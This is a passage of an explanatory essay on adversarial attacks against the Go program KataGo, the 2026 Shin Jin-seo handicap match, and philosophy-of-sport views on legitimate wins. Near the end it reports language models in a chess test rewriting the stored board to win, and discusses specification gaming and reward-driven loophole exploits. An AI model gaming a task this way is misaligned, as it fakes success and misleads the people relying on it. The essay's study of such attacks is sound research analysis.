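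The second adversary starts the game by passing several times. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could pass too and win at once by komi, but a KataGo setting prevented this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works with Black. The team thinks the adversary would have learned a different ring attack if the setting had been off, which seems likely given how many others they found.

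The nine rounds helped a victim that could search. The original adversary had won 97 per cent of games against Latest at 4,096 visits, while neither of these two adversaries won more than 5 per cent. But another adversary beats the final victim at 65,536 visits. The two weaker adversaries might also have improved with more training, since the original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred days before it suddenly learned an attack that worked against high search.

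Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 V100 days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attackers have the advantage. A defender has to find the attacks before training against them, so it needs the compute for both. It also has to cover every kind of ring, while an attacker needs only one that works. The team suggests looking for ways to generate a wide variety of attacks with less compute, or letting the victim keep learning while an opponent is trying to exploit it.

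### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

If KataGo misjudged rings because its network passes information from point to point, a network that works differently might avoid the error. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches of two by two points and lets any patch draw on information from any other within a single layer. They left the inputs, search and self-play method largely unchanged.

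The team trained the program from scratch, using only its own games, and enlarged the network from 4 layers to 8 and then 16. They estimated that an efficient version of this training would have taken 563 V100 GPU-days. The program learned more slowly than a convolutional one and needed a lot of search to play well. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating any person had reached at the time, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits.

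Three games against professionals roughly support these ratings. The program beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, and lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan, who played the flying dagger opening. It won a rematch in which Li had agreed to avoid that opening, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website.

Li's win also supports adding training positions by hand, because the transformer program had trained without the flying dagger positions that corrected KataGo's weakness in this opening. For this opening at least, self-play alone did not prevent the weakness in either kind of network.

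The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After a further 409 days of training, a new version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits, and found this attack the easiest of his new ones to carry out.

Including its earlier training, the adversary in this attack had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer program. The result is therefore weak evidence about how little computing an attack on a transformer needs, but it is good evidence that a change of network does not remove the ring weakness.

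The adversary still beats the transformer program on a 13 by 13 board. The program should be much safer on smaller boards if its weakness comes from having only 16 layers, too few to understand a large ring. The team also made an 11 by 11 position with a closed ring in which Black is winning. At 512 visits, the program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning. When the team changed one stone to open the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7 per cent. At 2,048 visits, the program evaluated the closed ring correctly, so search can correct this error on a small board.

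The transformer may still help a little. A convolutional network of the same playing strength, which the team trained for comparison, was somewhat more vulnerable to the original adversary. Another group built ResTNet, a hybrid of the two designs, in 2024. Tseng and colleagues report that it did better than a similarly sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions but still misjudged some of them.

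### KataGo since mid-2024

In May 2024, KataGo's developers also began to release larger, stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these, because doing so would have required adapting their software to a newer version of KataGo. Their 56 per cent win rate therefore applies to the strongest network of the older size, not to the strongest KataGo available that summer.

KataGo's training has continued since then. In the 2026 forum thread *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, de Groot gave the newest network a provisional rating of about 14,156. KataGo's ratings come from games between its own networks, so this one can't be compared with human ratings. It is also weak evidence of resistance to attacks, since Latest was far stronger than any person when it lost to the cyclic adversary.

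Wu gave the most direct recent account in an interview with the podcast All Things Go. Go Magic published an edited version, which its *Interviews* page dates 23 March 2026. The conversation may be older, because the host says the research on rings came out "a year or two ago".

Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But he considers making a neural network reliable in such positions an unsolved research problem.

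He used capturing races to illustrate why more training examples may not be enough. The result can depend on how many liberties each group has, whether the groups share them, how large their eyes are, and whether there is a ko, and sometimes three or four groups are involved. Training can cover most combinations, but a large enough ring with an unusual mixture of these features may still fool the network. A person can often learn the general idea from a few examples.

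The experiments up to 2024 support both parts of Wu's account. Training on positions from an attack reliably stopped that attack, but new adversaries then found rings that the training had not covered.

There appears to be no published, verified attack on a KataGo network released after May 2024. Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people can beat the best programs by playing like a fool, but he did not demonstrate this in a game against a particular version. The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that KataGo is now safe, because nobody seems to have repeated Tseng and colleagues' experiment on the larger networks, and both of the earlier retrained versions they tested lost to adversaries trained against them.

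A player who tries the original method on a current version of KataGo will probably fail. A research team with the old adversaries and a few hundred V100 GPU-days would have a better chance, though KataGo's larger networks and extra training on rings may have increased the computing needed.

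## The 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in conventional Go with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Baduk Association organised the match to mark ten years since Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Lee had played without a handicap, but Shin considers such a game unwinnable now, so the organisers needed terms under which either side might win.

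### The terms

Shin played Black and had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. White's komi was only half a point, according to Nate Morse, an American Go teacher whom Lantz interviewed in August 2026. Shin therefore kept the advantage of moving first, in addition to having an extra stone. Go programs estimate his starting lead at about 18.5 points.

Son quotes Shin's reason for not taking more than two stones: "I think three stones would give me the advantage." Before the organisers approached him, he had never lost a practice game to the program with three stones and had never won one with two, according to *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, a report on the 14 July press conference in the Korean newspaper 경향신문. He began to win some two-stone games once he prepared seriously. An official quoted in 박's *인류 최강 신진서, '2점 접바둑'으로 '최강 AI' 이길까* said that other professionals cannot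 hold out with three stones and sometimes lose with four.

Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to make each move within 20 seconds. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports. This setting is called "pondering off", because searching during the opponent's turn is known as pondering.

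The Go platform Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, it could search 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If a variation means a visit, that is about 200 times the 128 visits at which Wang and colleagues considered an older KataGo network superhuman. Shin had not played against the match system, but he expected it to be about as strong as the programs he practised with.

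세계일보, another Korean newspaper, reports that the organisers also let players resign only after two-thirds of the time limit had passed, and only if a large group had been captured or the gap had reached 30 points. Shin's resignation in the first game doesn't quite fit this rule, since by Son's account he was 28.8 points behind and had used about 63 per cent of his five hours. Perhaps the rule counted KataGo's time too, or the referee applied it loosely. No dispute seems to have followed.

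All three games went ahead regardless of the score. Shin received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, plus a luxury car for winning two.

### Three games

| Date | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from his starting lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | about 47 |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

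Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect the lead until the end. At the press conference, he put his chances below 10 per cent if the game turned into a fight and at 60 to 70 per cent or more if it came down to the endgame (류, 2026, *인공지능 잡으러 신공지능이 간다…신진서 “2승 이상 거두고 싶다*).

In the first game, the plan was in trouble by KataGo's second stone, which approached Black's corner from an unusual three spaces away. Hong Min-pyo, the national team's coach, said while commentating on television that he had never seen the move before. Shin thought it might have lost KataGo a point, but it took the game outside everything he had prepared over the previous month. Morse thinks Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him, became too defensive, and then overcompensated. Soon after move 100, Shin tried to trap a large white group in the centre. It escaped, KataGo captured five of his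 stones in the lower right, and a late ko fight didn't help him.

Two days later Shin steered the game into the flying dagger, the opening whose variations he had memorised and KataGo had learned from hand-picked training positions. *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (김, 2026) reports that the players made 53 moves in about five minutes and settled nearly a quarter of the board. Shin could have played a simpler variation but chose the most complicated one.

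The flying dagger is a joseki, a worked-out sequence that gives both players a roughly equal result in one part of the board. An equal result suits the player who is already ahead. Shin kept most of his 18 points, and KataGo had a quarter less of the board to win them back in. A strong human in KataGo's position might have accepted a slightly worse result in the corner to keep the game open.

Morse gives two reasons why KataGo allowed this: it has no information about whether its opponent has memorised a sequence, and it expected the complications to be hard for Shin. The second reason is doubtful if KataGo was on its normal settings, because its search then predicts the opponent's replies with its own network and does not assume the opponent will get confused. It may have rated each move as the best available without accounting for how much of the board was being used up.

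Shin then abandoned his plan and started a fight. At move 160, by 경향신문's count (*‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*), he cut through White's stones in the centre. KataGo's counterattack lowered his estimated chance of winning to 89 per cent, but he held on. He told reporters that he had looked at the clock before cutting and would not have done it if he had been short of time, so the five-hour limit directly affected how he won.

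Shin relied less on memory in the third game. KataGo opened on a different corner point, and Shin knew a reply that had led to familiar games with a high winning rate in practice. He thought for nearly two and a half minutes and played something else. 경향신문 presents this as a victory for human free will, which overstates the significance of one corner move. The rest of the game was quiet, as he had wanted from the start, with no major fight. He built up a large area from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory, and repeatedly counted the score.

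Morse thinks that Shin gave up some of those last seven points on purpose, choosing safe moves that left KataGo fewer chances to complicate the game. This only works for a player with points to spare. Shin himself said that in an even game he could not win by defending and would have to fight.

Both wins also depended on the size of the handicap. Morse values a full stone at about 14 points, more than either of Shin's winning margins, so with one stone fewer and the same play otherwise, Shin would have lost all three games.

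### Whether the settings favoured Shin

Some players complained online that the organisers had set the match up for a human win, partly through the time rules. KataGo made about 145 moves in the second game, so it could search for at most 48 minutes in a game that lasted 4 hours and 50 minutes. If it had also been allowed to search during Shin's turns, it could have computed for up to six times as long, although much of that search would have been on moves he didn't play.

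A more specific complaint is about KataGo's handicap mode. Ordinary self-play trains the program to look for the best move against an equal opponent. A player who starts 18 points behind needs a different approach, because she will still lose if both sides play sound moves. According to Morse, KataGo's developers also trained it in games where one copy searched more than the other and the weaker copy received a handicap. The stronger copy learned to play aggressive moves that a shallower search would fail to answer, and KataGo plays in this style in handicap mode.

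Morse told Lantz that some of these features were "tuned down a little bit" for the match, and he implies elsewhere that the mode was off. He thinks that with it on, KataGo would have made the fight in the second game harder and could have won. After the match, Shin said that AI's weakness is being "too perfect", since it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, according to The Korea Times. His remark may describe the configuration he faced more than KataGo in general.

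However, Morse's account of the settings is second-hand, and one move counts against it. He thought the strange approach move in the first game looked like a result of handicap mode, and he considers it possible but astoundingly unlikely with the mode off. The configuration file from the match would show whether the mode was on.

It also matters who chose the settings. When two people negotiate a handicap, each has a reason to resist terms that help the other. The terms of this match were agreed in advance, but possibly not by opposing sides, since nobody is reported to have bargained on KataGo's behalf. The match's sponsors, whom Morse describes as wealthy Korean businessmen who are fans of Shin and of AI, spoke afterwards of tuning KataGo up.

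Still, few people at the time thought the settings were too easy for Shin. Many in the Go world said one win for him would be a success, and according to The Korea Times some analysts thought a human might need six stones. Those expectations came largely from practice and casual online games. Morse says FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its two-stone games against professionals, but these are played at a minute a move. Nobody had tested how the best player would do with five hours and a large prize at stake, so the forecasts may have underestimated his chances with two stones even if the settings were fair.

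Shin was more cautious about the result than many headline writers were. He said that it did not compare with Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo, and that he was not confident he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. Three games is a very small sample. If his chance of winning each game were one in three, he would still win at least two of the three about 26 per cent of the time. If it were one in ten, the rate Morse gives for professionals against FineArt, he would do so about 3 per cent of the time. The match is therefore good evidence that Shin, under these conditions, does much better than professionals usually do in online games, but weak evidence that he is the favourite.

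Morse heard that the sponsors hope to answer the complaint by holding a match every year against whoever is then the top player, with a stronger KataGo each time. He expects next year's version may think during its opponent's turns and use handicap mode while still giving two stones. If Shin wins that too, the handicap might shrink to an even game without komi, with KataGo's settings turned back down. A series like this would measure the gap much better than one match if the organisers published the settings and changed only one or two at a time.

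### Cyclic attacks and the agreed terms

Neither Shin nor the organisers appear to have commented publicly on cyclic attacks, before or after the match. Their silence is not evidence of what they knew or intended. Ke Jie spoke in August of a weakness that lets people beat the best programs, and Morse addressed the subject directly when Lantz asked whether such weaknesses had played any part in Shin's wins.

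Morse answered that they had not. He added that Shin could have tried the ring attack, but it "would have been lame", because anyone could do it and people wanted to see Shin play KataGo for real. He also said the attack would no longer work, which is probably true of the original version but less certain for newly trained ones.

Kellin Pelrine's wins with the cyclic attack had led to some similar headlines three years earlier. Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* reported Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games as the first human victory over AI since Lee Sedol's. In 2026 김 called Shin the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the contests were very different.

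Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. Shin, the best player in the world, received two stones from KataGo and lost one game in three. The versions and settings differed, but no plausible difference explains why the weaker player could win with a handicap eleven stones less favorable. A handicap measures the difference in strength between two players only when both are playing the kind of game it was designed for. Shin's match gave a rough estimate of how far ahead of humans KataGo was in ordinary play. Pelrine's win did not measure that lead, but it revealed a fault in the program.

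Disclosing the match terms in advance made the result easier to judge. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) reported the handicap on 1 July, and the clock and hardware were public by 14 July. Anyone who thought the terms too generous could say so before the match and discount the result afterwards by a known amount. The operator of the bot that Pelrine beat had no such opportunity, because nobody could tell from the server's normal conditions what Pelrine knew.

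Shin studied KataGo for months and chose an opening partly because of how the program would respond to it, so preparation does not distinguish his play from a ring attack. The reported terms do not restrict his strategy. Morse objects to a ring attack because of what the audience had come to see, but nobody seems to have written that expectation into the conditions.

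## What makes a win legitimate: the cases compared

Shin's audience expected an ordinary game of Go, but the terms of the match did not require him to play one. Philosophers of sport disagree about whether such an unwritten expectation can bind a player, and about what a win needs besides the higher score. They developed their theories for runners, footballers and baseball players. If we apply these theories to Go programs, the cyclic win counts under all of them, but the passing win counts under only some.

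### Suits: the permitted means to a goal

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, distinguishes between winning a race and crossing the finish line ahead of the others. A runner who cuts across the infield can cross the line first, but she hasn't won. Suits calls crossing the line first the pre-lusory goal (from *ludus*, Latin for "game") because one can describe it without mentioning the game. A player wins only by reaching that goal through the lusory means, which are the ways the rules permit.

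Suits calls the rules that set these limits constitutive rules. They forbid the most efficient way to reach the goal. In boxing, for example, they forbid shooting the opponent, which would be the surest way to keep him on the floor for a count of ten. Players accept less efficient means because there would be no game otherwise, and Suits calls this acceptance the lusory attitude. His short definition of playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

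On Suits's account, the pre-lusory goal of Go is a final board on which the player has the higher count, and the permitted means are placing stones and passing. Both adversaries used only these means, so both wins are legitimate on this account.

Critics of the passing win thought that the adversary had not reached the goal, though, not that it had made an illegal move. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the goal is to have the higher count when every stone on the board is treated as alive, whereas people remove the dead stones before counting. Suits holds that a game's constitutive rules and its goal together set out all the conditions for playing it. If the goals differ, the games are strictly speaking different too, and the adversary won the one that both programs were playing.

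This answer splits Go into too many games. Japanese rules count prisoners and Chinese rules count stones on the board, so they also set different goals. Ke Jie would then play one game in Beijing and another in Seoul, although everybody calls both Go. The dispute over the passing win depends on when two sets of rules belong to the same game, and Suits gives no test for that.

His account also has to explain how a program can have an attitude. If a player must knowingly accept the rules, KataGo may never have played a game, and its victories over people would not be victories either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) assumes that computers can play games such as chess. One way to allow this is to attribute the attitude to the people who set up the match and restrict the program to legal moves. That works for the Go adversaries, which could make only legal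 moves.

### Formalism: whatever the written rules allow

Formalists hold that a sport consists of its written rules and that only those rules determine whether a player acted rightly. Philosophers usually count Suits among them, although his lusory attitude is not a written rule. For formalists, both the passing win and the cyclic win are legitimate, and Go players' dislike of one of them is irrelevant.

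A formalist would be happy with a Tromp-Taylor referee, which only has to count stones and trace paths of empty points. *Calling Balls and Strikes* (2026), an article by a Harvard law professor, argues that even the simplest ruling in baseball, whether a pitch was a ball or a strike, depends on shared practices and unwritten principles. The Tromp-Taylor count seems to be an exception, because a short program can produce it without judgement, but shared practice still played a part when somebody chose those rules over the American or Japanese ones.

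Formalism also can't settle cases that the rules don't cover. When Go Seigen beat Iwamoto in 1948, there were no official rules to determine whether he had won by one point or two. A formalist would have to conclude that the question had no right answer until someone found the committee's draft.

Strict formalists face a further problem with fouls. If a player who breaks a rule is no longer playing the game, Ke Jie stopped playing Go at move 18 of the second game of the LG Cup final, when he left a captured stone outside the bowl lid. Formalists usually reply by separating constitutive rules from regulative rules, which set penalties and determine how play resumes. Suits similarly treats rules with fixed penalties as extensions of the constitutive rules, so a hockey player who commits a tactical foul is still playing hockey.

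The line between the two kinds of rule is hard to draw. The philosopher Graham McFee points out that a footballer who handles the ball once to stop an attack commits an ordinary foul, but that if everybody did it all the time, they would be playing a different game. Carlson and Gleaves raise similar doubts about Luis Suárez's handball at the 2010 World Cup, which stopped a Ghanaian goal. The referee sent him off, Ghana missed the penalty, and Uruguay went through.

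A formalist can say that Byun won the second game of the LG Cup final because the rules in force gave it to him, but has no standard except other rules for judging the more serious complaint, that the penalty was too harsh. R. Scott Kretchmar has tried to supply such a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that people design games to provide a challenge of suitable difficulty, and a rule can fail to do this. By that standard, a rule that makes people capture every dead stone is poor, since it adds many moves and hardly any difficulty. Programs don't get bored, so the same rule does no harm in their games. Kretchmar's test gives a reason to choose different rules for people and programs, but no reason to take a win away afterwards.

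### D'Agostino: the ethos of a game

Fred D'Agostino argued in 1981 that a game also has an ethos, a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how people apply the rules in practice (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). For example, friends playing football in a park often ignore the offside rule, while professionals would never do so. Philosophers call views of this kind conventionalism.

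At a Go club, removing dead stones is part of the ethos. A player who scattered hopeless stones, passed and then demanded a Tromp-Taylor count would not persuade anyone that she had won. Computer Go has a different practice because two programs may not agree on which stones are dead. On D'Agostino's account, the passing win therefore counts in computer Go but not at a club. KataGo belongs to both settings, since people use it to play and study, but it learned by playing against itself in games scored by a program.

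The cyclic win counts in either setting. No convention protects a large group whose owner neglects to defend it.

Nate Morse and Ke Jie both looked down on the ring attack, but a person can disapprove of a win and still accept that it counts. Footballers, by convention, kick the ball out when somebody needs medical attention. A player who ignores this and scores will get a lot of abuse, but the goal will stand. Ke Jie seems to see the ring attack this way, since he said he would have beaten AlphaGo with it.

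The usual objection to conventionalism is that a convention may be a bad one. A team could have a convention of never passing to black players, but that would not justify the practice. A milder version of the problem arises in Go, where some Chinese professionals believed that no top player would report an opponent for a misplaced stone. Holding Byun to that belief would let a custom that Korean players may never have shared override a written rule that both sides had received.

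William Morgan, who defends conventionalism, replies that some conventions are deeper than others. Surface conventions solve recurring practical problems, while deep ones express what people take to be the point of the sport, such as the amateur ideal of playing for love of the game. Removing dead stones by agreement looks like a surface convention, since it saves time. The deep convention behind it may be that each area of the board belongs to whoever would hold it if play continued. By that standard, KataGo deserved to win the passing games. But critics ask how anyone can tell deep conventions from surface ones, and what would make a deep convention a good one. Two players who disagree about the passing win could each claim that the deeper convention supports their view.

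*Formalism Conventionalized* defends Suits by combining his definition with the philosopher David Lewis's theory of coordinating conventions, which are arrangements people follow because others do, such as driving on the same side of the road. On this view, people pick out and adapt the rules of a game by convention, and those rules can then determine who has won.

This fits computer Go better than D'Agostino's own version. A configuration file specifies the ruleset, KataGo's network receives the ruleset as input, and the passing win counts under it. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a convention needs at least two parties and the researchers wrote the file for both sides. But they chose the rules used most often in KataGo's training, so it is hard to see what KataGo's side would have asked for instead.

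### Simon and Russell: reading the rules by their purpose

In an 1887 baseball game, Reddy Mack of Louisville had just crossed home plate when he got in the way of Brooklyn's catcher, which let a teammate score. The rules only prohibited base runners from interfering with fielders, and Mack was no longer a base runner, but the umpire called the teammate out anyway. J. S. Russell, whose discussion the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the umpire was right. If the run had counted, players who had already scored could have kept holding back fielders, and baseball is not supposed to test wrestling skill.

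Robert Simon and Russell hold that officials should interpret rules in a way that protects the skills a sport exists to test. Philosophers call this view broad internalism, because its principles come from within the sport but go beyond its rules and conventions.

A referee who followed the umpire's example might refuse to count the adversary's hopeless stones. They stay on the board only because KataGo stops playing, and placing them takes little skill at Go. This is probably the best philosophical argument against the passing win, but the comparison is imperfect. Nobody seems to have foreseen what Mack did, whereas Tromp and Taylor knew that their rules counted dead stones as alive and dealt with the players' agreement in a comment.

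Accepting the passing win also would not ruin Go in the way that wrestling would have ruined baseball. A player can defeat the trick by capturing the stones, which doesn't lower her score under area scoring. If every opponent tried it, games would be longer and more tedious, but they would still be games of Go. Knowing when a game is over is arguably even one of the skills Go tests, as Ryu Shikun's game in the Kisei illustrates. Simon and Russell's view is a good reason to remove dead stones in games between people, but a much weaker reason to reverse a result under rules that both programs were using.

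Their verdict on the cyclic win is easier to reach, because the adversary surrounds a group, wins a capturing race and takes the stones off the board, all of which are central skills of the game. It plays badly elsewhere, but many people who win do too. Robert Butcher and Angela Schneider, who hold a related view, describe a contest as a way of finding out who is superior at the sport. The adversary is not generally superior to KataGo, but one game never settles which player is superior, and nobody cancels a result because the stronger player lost.

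Morgan complains that principles like these are too vague to guide an official. The passing win supports him, since people may disagree about whether Go tests control of the board or the ability to win under stated rules. Tao (2025), in *Revisiting broad internalism*, argues that Russell's idea of excellence is underdeveloped and should include moral virtues. This would help with the LG Cup, where Byun was entitled to report the misplaced stone but could have chosen not to. It doesn't help with the adversaries, which can only place a stone or pass and so have no opportunity to be generous or honest.

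Kretchmar objects instead that excellence is only one of the things that make sport worthwhile. It matters even less in the research games, because the team wanted to find out where KataGo fails and would have learned nothing about that from seeing the adversary play good Go.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the three attacks with Shin's wins on seven points. The row on rulesets concerns who would have won under other rules that Go players accept.

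| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack | Gift attack | Shin's two wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rules matched the victim's configuration | yes | yes | yes | nobody disputed it |
| Same winner under other accepted rulesets | no | yes | depends on the ko rule | yes |
| Victim at full strength | no, fails at 32 visits | yes, wins 72% at 10 million visits | partly, wins 91% at 512 visits | nearly, but no search during Shin's turns |
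| Attacker's resources | 0.13% of the victim's training compute | 14% of the victim's training compute | 1,697 V100 days on top of earlier training | months of study, two stones, five hours a game |
| Usable by a person | only with friendly pass on | yes, 14 wins in 15 games | only against KataGo without search | yes |
| Terms agreed beforehand | no, researchers ran both sides | no, researchers ran both sides | no, researchers ran both sides | yes, and published |

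Some of these points affect what a win shows but not whether it is legitimate. A grandmaster who beats a child at chess has won fairly but shown very little. Similarly, the passing win is less important because the victim played without search, but that doesn't make it unfair. The attacker's resources and whether a person can copy the method also mainly affect a win's significance.

Researchers and players want opposite things from a win. Wang and colleagues write that if a more efficient training method produced a stronger player than KataGo, they would hesitate to call it an attack. They were looking for an opponent that wins without being better at Go. Many Go players find such a win suspect because the winner isn't better at Go. The same game can therefore be a good result for the researchers and a poor one by tournament standards, even when everyone agrees on what happened in it.

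A win's legitimacy depends partly on whether the players agreed to the terms. Warren Fraleigh argues that players make a sport possible by agreeing to its rules, so a win gets some of its authority from the loser's consent. Shin's match fits this account best, although nobody is known to have negotiated on KataGo's behalf. In the laboratory games, the same team ran both programs, so there was no separate opponent to give consent. Kellin Pelrine's games on KGS fall in between, because the bot's operator had opened it to any legal strategy but may not have known about the one Pelrine used.

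### A candidate rule

The passing win and the cyclic win differ most in the row on rulesets. This difference suggests a simple rule, not taken from any published account, that a win is legitimate if and only if it holds under every ruleset that players treat as the same game.

The cyclic win passes this test, since a captured ring counts under every ruleset. The passing win fails, because KataGo wins once the players remove the dead stones. Applying the test requires assuming that the players agree correctly about which stones are dead, since American rules don't produce a result until they have agreed.

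If the Tromp-Taylor rules belong to the family, though, KataGo doesn't have a legitimate win either, because its lead disappears under them. The game then has no legitimate winner. That may be acceptable for a disputed experiment, but a tournament has to advance one of the players.

The gift attack shows that the rule is also unclear. The attack works only because positional superko prevents KataGo from recapturing. But if "survives" is judged by recounting the final board, the win passes, because the adversary's group has two eyes by then and is alive under every ruleset.

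But it could also mean asking what would have happened under the other rules. KataGo could have recaptured under American rules, which use situational superko, or Japanese rules, which use basic ko, and would probably have gone on to win. So whether the gift attack passes depends on the reading.

Recounting is easier to check, but it ignores how rules shape play. Asking what would have happened under different rules accounts for this, but nobody can answer that from the record alone. A different ko rule might have changed KataGo's moves long before the gift, and finding out would require playing new games.

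The rule does worst on games that nobody disputes. Area and territory scoring can give different winners in a very close game. Every stone a player places either stays on the board or becomes a prisoner. Losing a stone costs its owner one point under either method, because area scoring no longer counts the stone and territory scoring gives the opponent a prisoner. Leaving aside seki, the methods therefore differ only by the number of stones each side has placed:

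$$\text{Black's area lead} = \text{Black's territory lead} + (\text{black stones placed} - \text{white stones placed})$$

Suppose Black leads by six points of territory before komi and has placed one more stone than White, so her area lead is seven points. With a komi of 6½, she loses by half a point under territory scoring and wins by half a point under area scoring.

A larger komi for area scoring only moves the problem to other games. Suppose komi is 6½ under territory scoring and 7½ under area scoring, and both sides have placed the same number of stones. If Black leads by seven points before komi, she wins by half a point under territory scoring and loses by the same margin under area scoring.

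The candidate rule would wrongly disqualify all these wins. Players know which scoring method applies and choose their last moves accordingly. Taking the last neutral point gains a point under area scoring and nothing under territory scoring, so a winner who would have lost under the other method may well have played differently under it. Shin's wins would stand under either method, since he won by 4.5 and 11.5 points and the two methods would have differed by no more than two.

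One repair would be to ignore differences of a point or two. This would restore the half-point wins and still exclude the passing win, where the two counts in the 9 by 9 example are 54 points apart. But the idea of a fair win doesn't determine where to put the limit. A single dead stone in a small corner could shift the result by five points, and it is hard to say why that win should be more legitimate than one where the result shifts by fifty.

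A better fix is to judge a win only by the ruleset that both sides had before the first move. This explains why people accept half-point wins under either method. The passing win also counts as legitimate, because KataGo had the ruleset in its input and could have captured the dead stones without losing points. This standard is close to Suits's account, but it adds the condition that the loser must have been able to know the rules. A player on a Go server who suddenly faced a Tromp-Taylor count would have a valid complaint, but KataGo's supporters do not, as long as nobody describes the passing win as a victory in the game that people play on that server.

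### Attacks from outside the game

Two other experiments give the attacker powers that no player has. In 2022 Lan and colleagues added two moves to a Go position to confuse KataGo. According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo could then play badly with fewer than 50 search visits, even though the added moves hardly changed the winning chances it estimated with 800.

Wang and colleagues object that the altered position is unrealistic. KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input, and after the change these imply that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. They add that an attacker who can make the opponent play a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

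The point about resignation is decisive on who won. A player can't beat an opponent by choosing the opponent's moves. The point about realism is weaker as a criticism of the experiment, because people often use KataGo to review games in which it chose none of the moves. Strange sequences of moves are normal in those games, and a program that gives bad advice after two harmless moves has a fault worth knowing about. Wang and colleagues themselves changed single stones to find out how KataGo evaluates rings. Researchers can alter a board to diagnose a program's mistakes, as long as they don't count the result as a win.

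The other experiment comes from Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI. In 2025 it asked language models to beat a strong chess engine. The models could run commands on the computer that stored the game. Some altered the stored position so that the engine was losing, in some cases without any hint that ordinary play would fail.

These wins are illegitimate under all the theories. No chess rules allow a player to rewrite the position, no chess club accepts it by convention, and doing so tests none of the skills that chess is meant to test. Like Suits's infield runner, the models reached the desired state of affairs by means that the game forbids.

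Suits's argument implies that an instruction to win at chess already includes the rules, because winning at chess can't be described without mentioning chess, whereas a finish line can be described without mentioning a race. The models therefore can't be defended on the grounds that their instructions told them to win and did not mention fair play. A model that altered the position did not follow the instruction even literally, and only produced a board that would be scored as a win by a program that didn't check how the position arose.

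The Go adversaries could not break the rules, because their software allowed only legal moves. On Suits's view, a person who would cheat whenever she could get away with it is not really playing, even if she never gets the chance. That standard is hard to apply to a program, because a record of legal games doesn't show whether it would have broken the rules if the software had let it.

### Whose intention did the passing adversary violate?

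*Specification gaming* (2020), by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, defines its title phrase as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to turn the block upside down.

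The passing adversary does not clearly fit this definition, which requires an intended outcome, because it is hard to identify anyone whose intention the adversary violated. It does resemble the cases that fit, since its reward depended on winning and it learned to win without learning to play well.

The adversary's trainers had asked for any win over KataGo that began from an empty board and used legal moves, and they got one. They didn't require the adversary to play Go well. They were looking for a mistake by KataGo, and passing in a lost position is a mistake. They later stopped KataGo from passing early to find out whether it had other weaknesses, but that doesn't show that they hadn't wanted to find this one.

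Tromp and Taylor are no better candidates, since their rules plainly allow the win. David Wu wanted KataGo to win under many rulesets, including this one, but the adversary was not his program and was not required to do what he wanted.

The passing win does conflict with what the objecting Go players mean by winning, but they did not set the adversary's task. If the term covered every strategy that violated the expectations of people who had no part in writing the specification, it would be too broad to be useful, because almost any unusual strategy disappoints somebody.

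Krakovna and colleagues also note that exploiting a loophole may be perfectly acceptable when researchers use a game to test whether a learning method can solve hard problems, but can be a serious failure when they want a system to do something useful for people. The pass-adversary was a tool for testing KataGo, so by this reasoning its use of a loophole matters less than whether KataGo's mistake was real.

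The people who praised KataGo for passing saw this as a sort of reverse case, where a program fails to do what its training literally rewarded and ends up closer to what people want. This describes the outcome fairly but doesn't explain it, since KataGo stops passing this way as soon as it searches.

A clearer case of specification gaming occurred early in the gift adversary's training, when it tended to prolong ko fights until the move limit. The trainers' intention is easy to identify, because Tseng and colleagues changed the reward until the games finished normally.
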